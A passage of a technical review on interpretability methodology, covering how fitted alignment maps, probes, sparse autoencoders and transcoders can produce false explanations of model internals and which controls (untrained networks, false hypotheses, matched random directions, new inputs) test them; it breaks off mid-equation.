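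They then kept the same inputs and changed the hypothesis. A carry should change the answer by 10, but they trained the map to make it change the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9. Every version succeeded on at least 96.6% of swaps. No sensible algorithm for addition uses the carry to add 7, so the success with 10 is weak evidence that the model uses the carry to add 10. Other studies can easily repeat this control by keeping the variable, replacing its predicted effect with an absurd one, and fitting the map again.

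A third task gave a similar result. In Llama 3.1 8B, a learned map controlled whether the model called a review positive or negative by swapping the review's topic between food and entertainment. On new words, the swap made the intended label 37 times as likely relative to the other, although the adjectives stayed the same.

### Mapping the outputs and removing the subspace

Sutter and colleagues use two diagnostics to tell whether a fitted map has found a parasite. For the first, they plot the plane of the map's first two coordinates. At each point, they take a random test prompt, move its activation to that point within the plane, run the rest of the model and record how the output changes. They then mark where the prompts' original activations lie.

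As an idealised example, suppose prompts without a carry lie near $(-1,1)$ and prompts with one lie near $(1,-1)$. Swapping the first coordinate moves them to $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. In the parasitic cases, the two groups of prompts were separated along one diagonal, but the output changed only along the other. The difference between the groups therefore didn't itself change the model's answer.

For comparison, the same kind of map was fitted to a real rule, that singular subjects take singular verbs. At layer 2 of Pythia-1b, the singular prompts lay in the region where the model produces singular verbs, and the plural prompts lay in the region for plural verbs. Moving from one group to the other changed the verb the model produced.

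The position of the prompts relative to these regions is more reliable than the angle between the diagonals, because the 2×2 matrix can change angles. The diagnostic is also limited, because Sutter and colleagues have no general definition of when a model processes two directions independently, and the map is easy to inspect only because it uses two dimensions. Activations can also take values that ordinary inputs never produce, a problem that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines.

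The second diagnostic is ablation, which removes the fitted two-dimensional subspace. This lowered Llama's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces in ten trials left accuracy at 99.12% ± 0.13, so the fitted subspace mattered slightly more than a random one. We would expect a much larger drop if it held the only copy of the carry, because 45% of additions involve a carry from the ones column when digits are evenly distributed.

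Sutter and colleagues don't treat the small drop as proof, because models can compensate for missing parts. Ablation also doesn't help with the grammar rule, since the model never followed it and has no accuracy to lose.

The diagnostics also don't rule out a carry variable in Llama. The model could store one elsewhere, or in a form that no linear map can isolate. Searching with a more flexible map would make false matches even easier to find. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that with no restriction on the map, any network can be matched to any algorithm.

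## Limiting how much the fitted map can do

If an alignment map can be any invertible function, a perfect IIA is no evidence of how the network works. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves, under five assumptions, that for any task and any algorithm and network that solve it, some invertible map makes the two agree on every interchange intervention, even if the network computes its answer in a completely different way from the algorithm.

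The assumptions are fairly mild:

- Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of text and of digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. The researchers prove that a transformer with random weights meets this condition with probability 1, ignoring rounding.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it, whether or not any input produces that activation.
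- The network is deep and wide enough for each of the algorithm's variables to have its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

### How the map can do the computing

The small AND network from the previous section outputs "true" if its two neurons sum to more than 1.8. One false hypothesis is that it first checks whether its two inputs differ, then outputs "true" if the first input is 1 and they don't. This algorithm gives the right answer in all four cases, but the network only adds two weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold.

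Suppose the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are numbered 1 to 4, and the map sends the activation for input $n$ to the point $(n,n)$. The first coordinate is supposed to hold the variable "the inputs differ". Let (1,0) be the base and (0,0) the source. With the source's value for the variable, the algorithm outputs "true", because the first input is 1 and the inputs are treated as equal. In the network, replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's turns $(3,3)$ into $(1,3)$.

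No input has the code $(1,3)$, so whoever builds the map can choose which activation it stands for. Choosing $(2,2)$, which sums to 4, makes the network output "true", as the false hypothesis predicts. The builder can also give each of the other 11 mixed codes its own unused activation, with a sum on whichever side of 1.8 produces the predicted output. A rotation doesn't allow these choices, and for this pair of inputs, swapping one rotated coordinate could raise the sum from 1.28 to 1.35 at most, so the network would still output "false".

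The general proof works the same way. The map gives every input a code in which each coordinate identifies the whole input. This is possible because the inputs are countable and the real numbers are not. After a swap, the coordinates identify both the base and the source, which is enough to work out the algorithm's answer. The inverse map then sends the mixed code to an unused activation that leads to this answer. One is always available because a small enough change to an activation leaves the answer the same, so each answer has a whole region of activations. The map has carried out the algorithm, and the later layers only turn the resulting activation into an output.

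Only runs without a swap require the network to solve the task, because in those runs the map and its inverse cancel and the network gives its own answer. IIA scores only runs with a swap, so a network that can't do the task may still score 100%.

### Trained and untrained networks

The researchers tested how much of this happens in practice by fitting increasingly flexible maps: groups of neurons, rotations, and reversible neural networks (RevNets), whose layers have exact inverses. They scored every map on unseen examples.

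One test repeated the original DAS experiments on deciding whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. With rotations, the IIA for the algorithm that checks each pair separately fell substantially in the third layer, so an analyst would conclude that the results of the two checks are easier to find in the earlier layers. With a ten-layer RevNet, the IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers. In networks with random weights, the most flexible map reached an IIA above 80% in the best of five runs. Simpler maps scored higher only as training went on.

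One hypothesized algorithm copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50%, the level of guessing, with every map tested, although the theorem implies that a suitable map exists. The RevNet could fit this algorithm to 1,000 training pairs with an IIA above 99%, but it didn't get past 55% on the full training set of 1,280,000. The original model had kept all the inputs distinct, but it had moved inputs with the same two equality results to within about 0.0003 of each other in the third layer, compared with 0.015 for inputs with different results. The RevNet apparently lacked the capacity to separate inputs that close together. A failed fit therefore doesn't refute a hypothesis, even when the map is flexible.

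For language models, the researchers returned to the task of completing a sentence about two people with the right name. The hypothesised variable records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA ("Mary and John ... John gave it to Mary" is ABBA), and the algorithm uses this order to pick the final name. Of the four Pythia models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. Yet RevNets reached an IIA of 100% in randomly initialised models of every size, which would imply that these models implement the algorithm even though they cannot do the task. In the two smallest models, IIA was lower after training than before it. The researchers suggest that training made these models' activations vary mainly along a few directions, so the information was harder for the map to use.

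The largest model began to solve the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet fitted it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. RevNets with one or two layers became perfect only as training advanced, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model, roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. The researchers are tempted to trust the rotation for this reason, but say they can't justify doing so formally. They also point out that rotations sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may supply part of the answer.

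### When the test inputs are new

The map in the proof is a lookup table, and building it requires knowing every input in advance. So the theorem gives no reason to expect a map fitted to some inputs to work on others. But the RevNets fitted to random language models did work on unseen sentences.

A further experiment suggests why. The original test used new sentences but the same names as the training set. When the researchers tested on a separate set of names, the RevNet failed on the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. It still scored perfectly on the trained model, where a rotation also scored reasonably high. In the random model, the map had probably learned to recognise particular names, which the original test couldn't reveal.

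Passing this stricter test still doesn't confirm a hypothesis, because parasite features can also generalize to new inputs. The map that made the carry add 7 in Llama 3.1 8B also worked on addition problems outside its training set.

### The older debate about probes

Researchers had a similar argument about probes several years earlier. If a probe predicts parts of speech from a model's activations, either the activations make this information easy to read or the probe has learned the task itself. To tell these apart, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

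They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an older language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 20 on the random one, so its small advantage may come from its greater ability to memorise. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, didn't reliably help. Selectivity, the difference in accuracy between the real and random tasks, can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

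Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite policy of always using the best-performing probe. They treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between the activation $R$ and the property $T$, which is how much knowing $R$ reduces the uncertainty about $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T\mid R).$$

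Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tags without the activation, $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains with it, and $H_q(T\mid R)$ is the probe's average loss. Suppose the tags have an entropy of 3 bits, a linear probe has a loss of 0.5 bits, and a larger probe has a loss of 0.3 bits. The linear probe's loss implies that the activation contains at least 2.5 bits of information about the tags, and the larger probe's loss raises this lower bound to 2.7 bits. On this view, choosing a simple probe only makes the estimate worse.

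The argument is sound for claims that information is present, but it makes those claims nearly trivial. If every sentence produces different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues draw this conclusion and say the field needs a formal account of how easily information can be extracted. Pimentel later co-wrote the theorem about alignment maps, which relies on the same assumption. This defence of powerful probes doesn't extend to alignment maps, because analysts fit them to learn how the model computes, not how much information it holds.

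Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction directly. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels, each with $K$ possible values. The sender splits the labels into blocks $B_1, \dots, B_S$ and transmits the first block without any compression. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block, and they repeat this until they reach the end. The total cost in bits is

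$$L = |B_1|\,\log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S}\;\sum_{(x,y)\in B_j}\log_2\frac{1}{q_j(y\mid x)},$$

where $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first block, and $q_j(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the probe trained on the blocks before $B_j$ gives to the correct label $y$ of activation $x$. A probe that learns the pattern from few examples makes the total short, even if a slower one would end up equally accurate.

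The difference was clearest in ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without their context. A probe there was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to transmit, compared with 173 for the real ones. The measure also separated trained from untrained models. In another experiment on parts of speech, probes were 97.8% accurate on the trained model's first contextual layer and 95.7% accurate when that layer had random weights, but the number of kilobits needed to transmit the tags rose from 192 to 294. An analyst can apply a similar test to alignment maps by plotting IIA on new inputs against the number of training pairs.

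Control tasks can mislead because they assume that the activations contain nothing that helps with random labels, so any success must come from the probe. A capable model may break that assumption, and a high control score would then be partly due to the model. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although another experiment had suggested the opposite.

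### Does a rock run every program?

Philosophers faced the same problem when they asked when a physical object, such as a brain, counts as carrying out a computation. A simple answer is that it does if some mapping turns the object's successive states into those of the computation. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) objected that almost anything would then qualify. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of different states, and someone could label them with the steps of any program. These objections became known as triviality arguments.

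David Chalmers replied with stricter conditions. The mapping must also hold for what the object would have done in other circumstances, and each component of the computation's state must correspond to a component of the object's state. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) see the theorem about alignment maps as a stronger triviality argument because it holds even under conditions like these. In the theorem, each variable has its own coordinate, and the match covers the effects of interventions.

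They define implementation relative to a class of allowed maps. If any map is allowed, they are inclined to accept the strange result that the network implements every algorithm for its task, because the map does give real control over the network's output. But they say such a claim can be true without explaining much. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do with new inputs or after more training, since we rarely want to explain only the behaviour we have already observed.

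Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If the child has learned the general algorithm, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should succeed when arrows replace the faces. The same prediction for a neural network is plausible only if new inputs set the hypothesised variable correctly without the analyst's help. There is little reason to expect this if the map relies on a form the network does not use. Geiger and colleagues see this as a partial argument for linear maps, since later layers can easily read linearly available information.

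This answer is useful to analysts because it turns a dispute about definitions into a test on the unmodified model. The false algorithm in which the carry adds 7 would fail the test because it predicts wrong answers to ordinary addition problems. But prediction can't distinguish between two algorithms that give the same answers on every input, and analysts most need interventions in those cases.

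### Choosing the map and its controls

The analyst should choose the class of maps, the layers to search and the number of coordinates to swap before looking at any scores. In the equality networks, IIA was higher with a wider RevNet and with more swapped coordinates. An analyst who tries several settings and reports only the best has effectively used a more flexible map than the one in the report.

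If the analysis includes several maps, the report should give the IIA for each. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends this for probes, keeping each probe unless another is both simpler and more accurate. For alignment maps, the report should also include results for an untrained network and a false hypothesis. Suppose a rotation scores 85% on the trained model and 52% on an untrained copy, while an eight-layer RevNet scores 99% and 98%. The rotation's 85% is much better evidence than the RevNet's 99%, because the RevNet scores almost as high on the untrained copy.

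The untrained network used as a control needs the same architecture, training pairs and fitting procedure as the real one, and at least as much fitting time. When the researchers fitted a RevNet to the randomly initialised 31-million-parameter Pythia, the loss plateaued between steps 4,000 and 6,000, then dropped suddenly. Anyone who stopped at step 5,000 would have wrongly concluded that fitting the control had failed to produce a match. The smallest models also needed higher numerical precision and a different learning rate for the fit to work at all.

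Testing on an untrained network won't catch every false match, because a parasite feature connects two directions that the model learned for other purposes, and a network with random weights may have neither. The analyst therefore also has to fit a false hypothesis to the trained model, using a variable that takes each value equally often and requires equally large changes in the output.

The control should keep any shortcut that could explain the real result. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, hidden states from early in a chain of reasoning recovered more often than later ones, so a probe could predict recovery from position alone. The researchers shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position, which preserves this shortcut but removes any other link between the states and their labels. All 50 of their main probes still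 beat this control. The area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, was higher by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. An analyst fitting an alignment map could similarly shuffle the variable's values among sentences with the same names.

Test inputs should differ from the inputs used to fit the map in whatever the map could have memorised. For the sentences about giving, that means new names, and preferably new objects and sentence patterns too. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) also recommends intervening on several variables at once, because changing one at a time can miss interactions between them. It further recommends giving each variable a separate part of the system and penalising maps that leave out real causal influences. However, it warns that a sufficiently complicated map can still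 pass.

### When a rotation is too simple

Allowing only rotations can miss part of what a network does, because the network may use a feature that no rotation can isolate. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time, trained to repeat a sequence. These networks store each symbol along its own direction, with an order of magnitude that depends on the symbol's position. Suppose an A in first place adds 1 along the A direction and an A in second place adds 0.1, so that "AA" gives 1.1. No fixed direction then holds the second symbol. The network needs that symbol to repeat the sequence, but an analyst using rotations couldn't swap it without disturbing the first.

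A linear map can handle some curved arrangements. For example, some language models place the days of the week on a circle. Because a circle lies in a plane, a rotation can represent the day in two coordinates, and swapping those coordinates between inputs transfers the whole day. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model, at the time of writing, that had a causal role and a truly nonlinear representation. Sutter and colleagues put more weight on the growing evidence that linear features may not be enough. They encourage researchers to use more expressive maps when simple ones fail, as long as the researchers check carefully for parasites.

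It can be hard to tell which situation applies. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* includes a logic task in which the network could compute two AND statements and then combine them with OR. In the last two layers, the rotation's IIA for this algorithm rose early in training and then fell, while the RevNet's remained nearly perfect. The researchers tentatively suggest that the network switched from a linear code to a nonlinear one. But RevNets often scored above 80% on this task in untrained networks too, so their high score doesn't establish that the network made this switch.

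An analyst in this position should add only the flexibility that a specific hypothesis requires. If the hypothesis is that magnitude encodes position, the map can be limited to separating orders of magnitude along each symbol's direction, which gives it far less freedom than a general RevNet. The analyst must then repeat the untrained-network and false-hypothesis controls with the new map, because the low scores they gave with a rotation no longer apply.

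## Mapping a finding back and testing it in the original model

Even if a map passes its controls, the finding is still in transformed coordinates. To learn whether the finding holds for the trained network, the analyst has to map it back to the original space and run five checks there. The order matters because a failure in one check makes the later ones hard to interpret.

1. Apply the transform and then its inverse, with nothing in between, and confirm that the model's outputs stay the same.
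2. Splice in the reconstruction and measure how much the outputs change.
3. Remove or change a single feature.
4. Make changes of the same size in random directions and compare the effects.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on kinds of input that played no part in fitting the transform or the decomposition.

A probe or a DAS direction gives no reconstruction, so the analyst can skip the second step for those.

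### The round trip

If the transform has an exact inverse, applying it and then inverting it should change the model's outputs only through rounding. A larger change usually means a bug, such as subtracting the mean and not adding it back. Rounding errors can also be large enough to matter. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 4 near 1,000. The rounding error in a massive activation can therefore be larger than the signal in a weak direction, so the analyst should compute the transform in 32-bit precision.

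A transform that drops some directions will change the model's outputs even if the code has no bugs, so the analyst should record the effect of the transform separately. If mapping the activations into the transformed space and back raises the loss by 0.1, and doing the same with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the transformed activations raises it by 0.3, a third of the increase comes from the transform.

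The round trip doesn't show that the analyst has converted the features correctly. Applied in reverse for $z = D(x-\mu)$, the rules for directions and readouts turn a direction $u$ and a readout $r$ into

$$d = D^{-1}u, \qquad w = D^\top r$$

in the original space. To check the conversion, add $u$ to one transformed activation and map the result back, then compare it with $x + d$. The two vectors should match. Code that treats $r$ as a direction can pass the round trip and still put every later intervention in the wrong place.

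### How a splice score of 0.95 can be poor

Suppose the model's loss is 3.0 originally, 3.3 with the reconstruction spliced in and 9.0 with the activation ablated. The splice score is

$$\frac{9.0-3.3}{9.0-3.0} = 0.95 .$$

Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. It has risen 35%, from 20.1 to 27.1. The score looks good only because the baseline is a model with one layer's entire activation missing, which can barely predict text. With a milder baseline loss of 6.0, the same reconstruction would score 0.90. The analyst should always report the added loss, because it would still be 0.3.

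Recent SAEs still raise the model's loss noticeably when spliced in. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a Top-K SAE with 64 active features on Gemma-2-2B. Splicing it in raised the loss from 2.476 to about 2.60, a 13% rise in perplexity. They also cite an earlier result for GPT-4, where a spliced Top-K SAE raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute.

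The damage grows quickly when researchers splice in SAEs at several layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues measured a loss of 2.60 with one SAE, 3.55 with three and 9.88 with five. A model that ignored the context and predicted tokens by their overall frequency would do better than the model with five SAEs. Good splice scores at single layers therefore don't support an explanation that chains features across those layers.

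To reduce the damage, Chen and colleagues froze the SAE and trained small changes to the language model's weights. This removed 30% to 55% of the added loss for a public set of SAEs on the Gemma 2 models. With seven SAEs in Llama, it cut the loss from 7.83 to 2.78. However, those SAEs now describe the adapted model, so an analyst with a question about the original model has to test the features without the weight changes.

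Reconstruction error can't replace the splice test, as the conflicting scores of whitened and multi-layer SAEs showed. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, describes the same conflict across model sizes. At fixed sparsity in the middle layers, the share of variance explained can rise with model size because the activations' variance grows, while the spliced model's behaviour gets worse. A personal log is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible.

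### Failures that the total hides

Suppose one token in 1,000 concerns a court case, and the reconstruction raises the loss on those tokens by 3.0, so that the model gives the correct token a twentieth of its former probability. Averaged over all tokens, the loss rises by only 0.003, and a splice score with the baselines above falls by 0.0005. An analyst who cares about court cases would have to measure the added loss on those texts separately, and should also look at the tokens where the loss rises most across all texts.

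Training a larger SAE may not fix such failures. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstruct the same contexts poorly. The length of the error vector was also highly predictable from the activation, so these errors are far from random. Agreement between a small and a large SAE is therefore poor evidence that neither has missed anything.

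A good total also doesn't show that any single feature is reliable, because very different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026) compares SAEs trained from different random seeds by matching each feature direction to its most similar counterpart. In a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, reconstruction loss levelled off by the 20th pass through the data, when the dictionaries were no more alike than random ones. Their average cosine similarity kept rising for over 1,000 passes and eventually reached 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level. Stopping training when the loss levelled off would have produced features that another seed wouldn't reproduce.

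Readable labels don't make up for this. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) found that SAEs often got similar reconstruction and interpretability scores whether the underlying model was trained or randomly initialised.

### Removing or changing one feature

Barez and colleagues suggest testing an SAE feature for necessity, sufficiency and specificity. A feature is necessary if removing it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if activating it alone produces the behaviour. It is specific if its effects match the concept it is supposed to represent and don't extend to other concepts.

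To remove a feature with value $f(x)$ and mapped-back direction $d$, the analyst computes

$$\tilde x = x - f(x)\,d .$$

The subtraction should start from the original activation $x$. If it starts from the reconstruction $\hat x$, the result combines the feature's effect with the SAE's error. With the losses above, removing a feature from the reconstruction might give a loss of 3.32. Comparing this with the original 3.0 would greatly overstate the feature's importance, because 0.30 of the increase comes from the splice. The remaining 0.02 measures the feature's effect in the spliced model, not in the original.

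It is hard to know how large an effect to expect from a good feature. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, provide a yardstick by building features from known labels. They returned to GPT-2 Small and the sentences in which John gives something to Mary. Each prompt has three attributes: the name that appears once, the name that repeats, and which of them comes first. The feature for "the single name is Mary" is the average activation over prompts with that property, minus the average over all prompts. They then approximate an activation $a$ as

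$$a \approx \hat a = \bar a + u_{\text{single name}} + u_{\text{repeated name}} + u_{\text{order}},$$

where $\bar a$ is the overall average. This yardstick suits transformed spaces well. A linear map turns differences between averages into the same differences between mapped averages, so whitening doesn't change which features it gives.

Makelov and colleagues first tested whole reconstructions, in groups of attention heads that earlier work had identified as important for the task. Let $\Delta$ be the model's average preference for the correct name over the repeated one, measured as a difference in log-probability. Its normal value is about 3.3. Their two scores are

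$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\Delta(\hat a)}{\Delta(a)}, \qquad \text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta(\bar a + a - \hat a) - \Delta(\bar a)|}{|\Delta(a) - \Delta(\bar a)|} .$$

The necessity test keeps the average and the reconstruction error, $a - \hat a$, but deletes everything else. If the error contains nothing useful for the task, the model should do as badly as with the average alone. For example, if the preference is 3.3 normally, 0.3 with the average and 0.9 with the average plus the error, necessity is $1 - 0.6/3.0 = 0.8$. The remaining 0.2 comes from information the reconstruction missed.

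The next test changed one attribute. To change the name from John to Mary, they subtracted John's feature and added Mary's. They then checked whether the model predicted the same token as it did with the activation from a prompt containing Mary. For SAEs, they allowed one feature to be removed and another added, and searched for the pair that brought the activation closest to the target.

An edit can succeed by replacing nearly everything. An SAE with about 100,000 features could have one for every combination of the three attributes. It would reconstruct each activation almost perfectly with a single active feature, but changing the name would also overwrite the rest. Makelov and colleagues therefore measured what share of the reconstruction the edit removed. With $b$ for the decoder's constant term, feature $i$ has the weight

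$$\frac{(f_i d_i)^\top(\hat a - b)}{\lVert \hat a - b\rVert^2},$$

and these weights sum to 1. Unlike the averages, they depend on the coordinates, because they use dot products. An analyst who trained the SAE in a whitened space should compute them after mapping back.

Ordinary ReLU SAEs trained on these prompts did well on the sufficiency and necessity tests but were much worse than the labelled features at changing one attribute. So their reconstructions held the right information, but individual features didn't separate the attributes. Gated and Top-K SAEs came close to the labelled features, especially when the search could use any active feature, but did less well when the researchers chose features by how closely their activity matched the attribute. ReLU SAEs trained on general web text did worse on all of these tests. As a control, the researchers froze an SAE's feature directions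 at their random starting values, and its edits were much less successful.

The main weakness of this approach is that it requires knowing the right attributes in advance. Earlier research had identified them for this task, and the sentences follow a fixed template. For a feature found in open-ended text, the analyst may have to build labelled examples for that concept and compare the SAE feature with the average difference between them.

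### Random directions of the same size

Any large enough change will affect the output, so a feature's effect means little without a control. The choice of control has already altered one well-known conclusion about SAEs, that their errors are unusually harmful. That conclusion came from a 2024 experiment in which researchers replaced residual-stream activations in GPT-2 Small with either SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. The gap remained when the researchers replaced the activation of only one token, so it didn't come from errors accumulating over the text.

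*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) repeated the comparison with a more realistic baseline that accounts for the covariance of real activations. Ordinary SAE errors had effects close to those of this baseline. A uniformly random direction in 768 dimensions lies mostly along directions in which activations hardly vary, and GPT-2 appears less sensitive to those. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) likewise found the model more sensitive to changes toward activations it produces than to random changes. The original measurements are still valid, but much of the gap seems to come from using uniformly random directions as the baseline.

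Step size also matters. When researchers moved an activation in GPT-2, the output typically changed little at first, then changed steadily more as they moved it further. For end-to-end SAEs, extending the reconstruction error had little effect up to a length of about 50, then the effect rose sharply. A feature could therefore look unimportant at one step size and important at another, so the analyst should test several.

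Whitening complicates the matching because steps of equal size in the whitened space can have different sizes in the original space. With the earlier variances of 4 and 0.01, a whitened step of 1 moves the activation by 2 along the first direction and by 0.1 along the second. A step of 1 in the original space is half a standard deviation along the first direction and ten standard deviations along the second.

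In a real model, the difference can be large enough to determine the result. In Pythia-160M, for example, Delisle and Tan measured a dominant direction that holds 93% of the variance in 768 dimensions. A whitened step along that direction is about $\sqrt{0.93\times 768} \approx 27$ times as long in the original space as a typical random whitened step of the same size. A feature along it would probably disturb the model more than the random controls do, even if the model were no more sensitive to that direction than to any other. A feature along a low-variance direction would have the opposite problem, because the controls would disturb the model far more than it would.

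The analyst therefore has to say in which space the control was matched. The original length is the size of the change that the network receives, while the whitened length measures how unusual the change is. It is often possible to match both. Write the feature direction in whitened principal-component coordinates as $c = (c_1, \dots, c_d)$ and flip the sign of each coordinate at random. With $\varepsilon$ ignored, the squared lengths are

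$$\sum_i c_i^2 \ \text{ (whitened)}, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i c_i^2 \ \text{ (original)},$$

and neither depends on the signs. Each set of flips gives a new control. This fails if nearly all of the feature lies along one principal component, because the flipped versions then lie almost on the same line as the feature. In that case, the analyst can compare the feature with other directions of similar variance.

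The control also has to change the same tokens by the same amounts. If the feature's value is 3 on one token and 0 on the next, the random direction needs those values too.

### When the inputs change

A decomposition can pass all of these checks on familiar text but fail on other inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on tasks where they could control exactly how test inputs differed from the training data. They then simplified part of each model, as researchers often do before interpreting a model, and compared the simplified model's predictions with the original's.

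The first task was matching brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to 10 deep. A two-layer model had to predict each closing bracket that came at least 10 positions after its opening bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the queries and keys in the second layer's attention, which finds the most recent unclosed bracket. One version kept only the leading directions from a singular value decomposition (SVD), which is closely related to principal components, and another replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. They fitted both to 1,000 training sequences.

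With only four dimensions left, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on familiar arrangements of brackets, but it often gave different answers on new arrangements, where the original was still almost perfectly accurate. An analyst who tested only familiar arrangements would reasonably conclude that those four dimensions explain the attention. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, the original reached about 75% accuracy. Keeping eight dimensions still lost some of that ability, causing errors at depths 11 and 12 that the original did not make.

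The leading directions captured coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which was often enough for familiar sequences. The simplification had removed directions with less variance, which apparently held the finer distinctions needed for new sequences.

A third simplification put all the attention on the highest-scoring position. It performed as well as the original on familiar and new arrangements, and slightly better on deeper nesting. The original sometimes gave the right position the most attention but still made a mistake because it spread too much attention over other positions. An analyst who relied on the simplified version would therefore have overestimated how well the original handles deeper nesting. The right test is whether the two versions make the same predictions, including the same mistakes.

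Friedman and colleagues found a similar pattern in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java functions. They reduced the queries and keys of one attention head at a time to fewer dimensions, then measured how often the prediction stayed the same on characters that the original model predicted correctly. Agreement was higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, and the gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the function. Reducing one head to 16 dimensions lowered agreement on those words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in one of the other languages. That head seemed to copy whatever had followed an earlier occurrence of the same text.

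There was no visible gap on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. The gap was smaller for whitespace and keywords, which depend more on nearby text. The experiments covered small models and simplified one component at a time, so they don't show how large the gap would be in a current language model.

An invertible transform can't cause this problem by itself, because mapping activations through it and back recovers them exactly on every input. The problem comes from what the analyst discards or approximates after the transform, including an SAE's reconstruction error. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, although a weak but important feature could still be lost. The new inputs should vary something that the explanation treats as irrelevant. If a feature supposedly tracks court cases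 in general, it should behave the same way in another language or in dialogue, and removing it there should have the predicted effect.

### Stand-ins for a computation

An SAE approximates an activation, but some methods replace part of the computation itself. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP and predicts its output through a sparse set of features:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{out}}z + b_{\text{out}} .$$

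The prediction $\hat y$ can be accurate even if the transcoder reaches it by another route. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, demonstrates this with a layer that outputs the absolute value of each input coordinate. The layer uses two neurons per coordinate:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learned these neurons as its features. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a feature that recognised this input, $p$, and produced the whole output. This reduced the sparsity penalty because one feature could replace three. The original layer treats $p$ like any other input, so an analyst relying on the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the layer had memorised $p$.

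A small intervention can reveal the difference. Suppose the memorising feature adds $p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(p^\top x - 2)$ and no other feature is active near $p$. At $p$, the transcoder correctly outputs $(1,1,1)$ in the first three coordinates. If the third input falls to 0.5, the original layer outputs $(1,1,0.5)$, but the transcoder outputs $(0.5,0.5,0.5)$ because its first two outputs also depend on the third input.

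Olah proposes using such differences in training by matching the Jacobians, the matrices of slopes from inputs to outputs. For a random vector $v$ with the identity as its covariance,

$$\mathbb E_v\,\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}v - J_{\text{transcoder}}v\rVert^2 = \lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\rVert_F^2 ,$$

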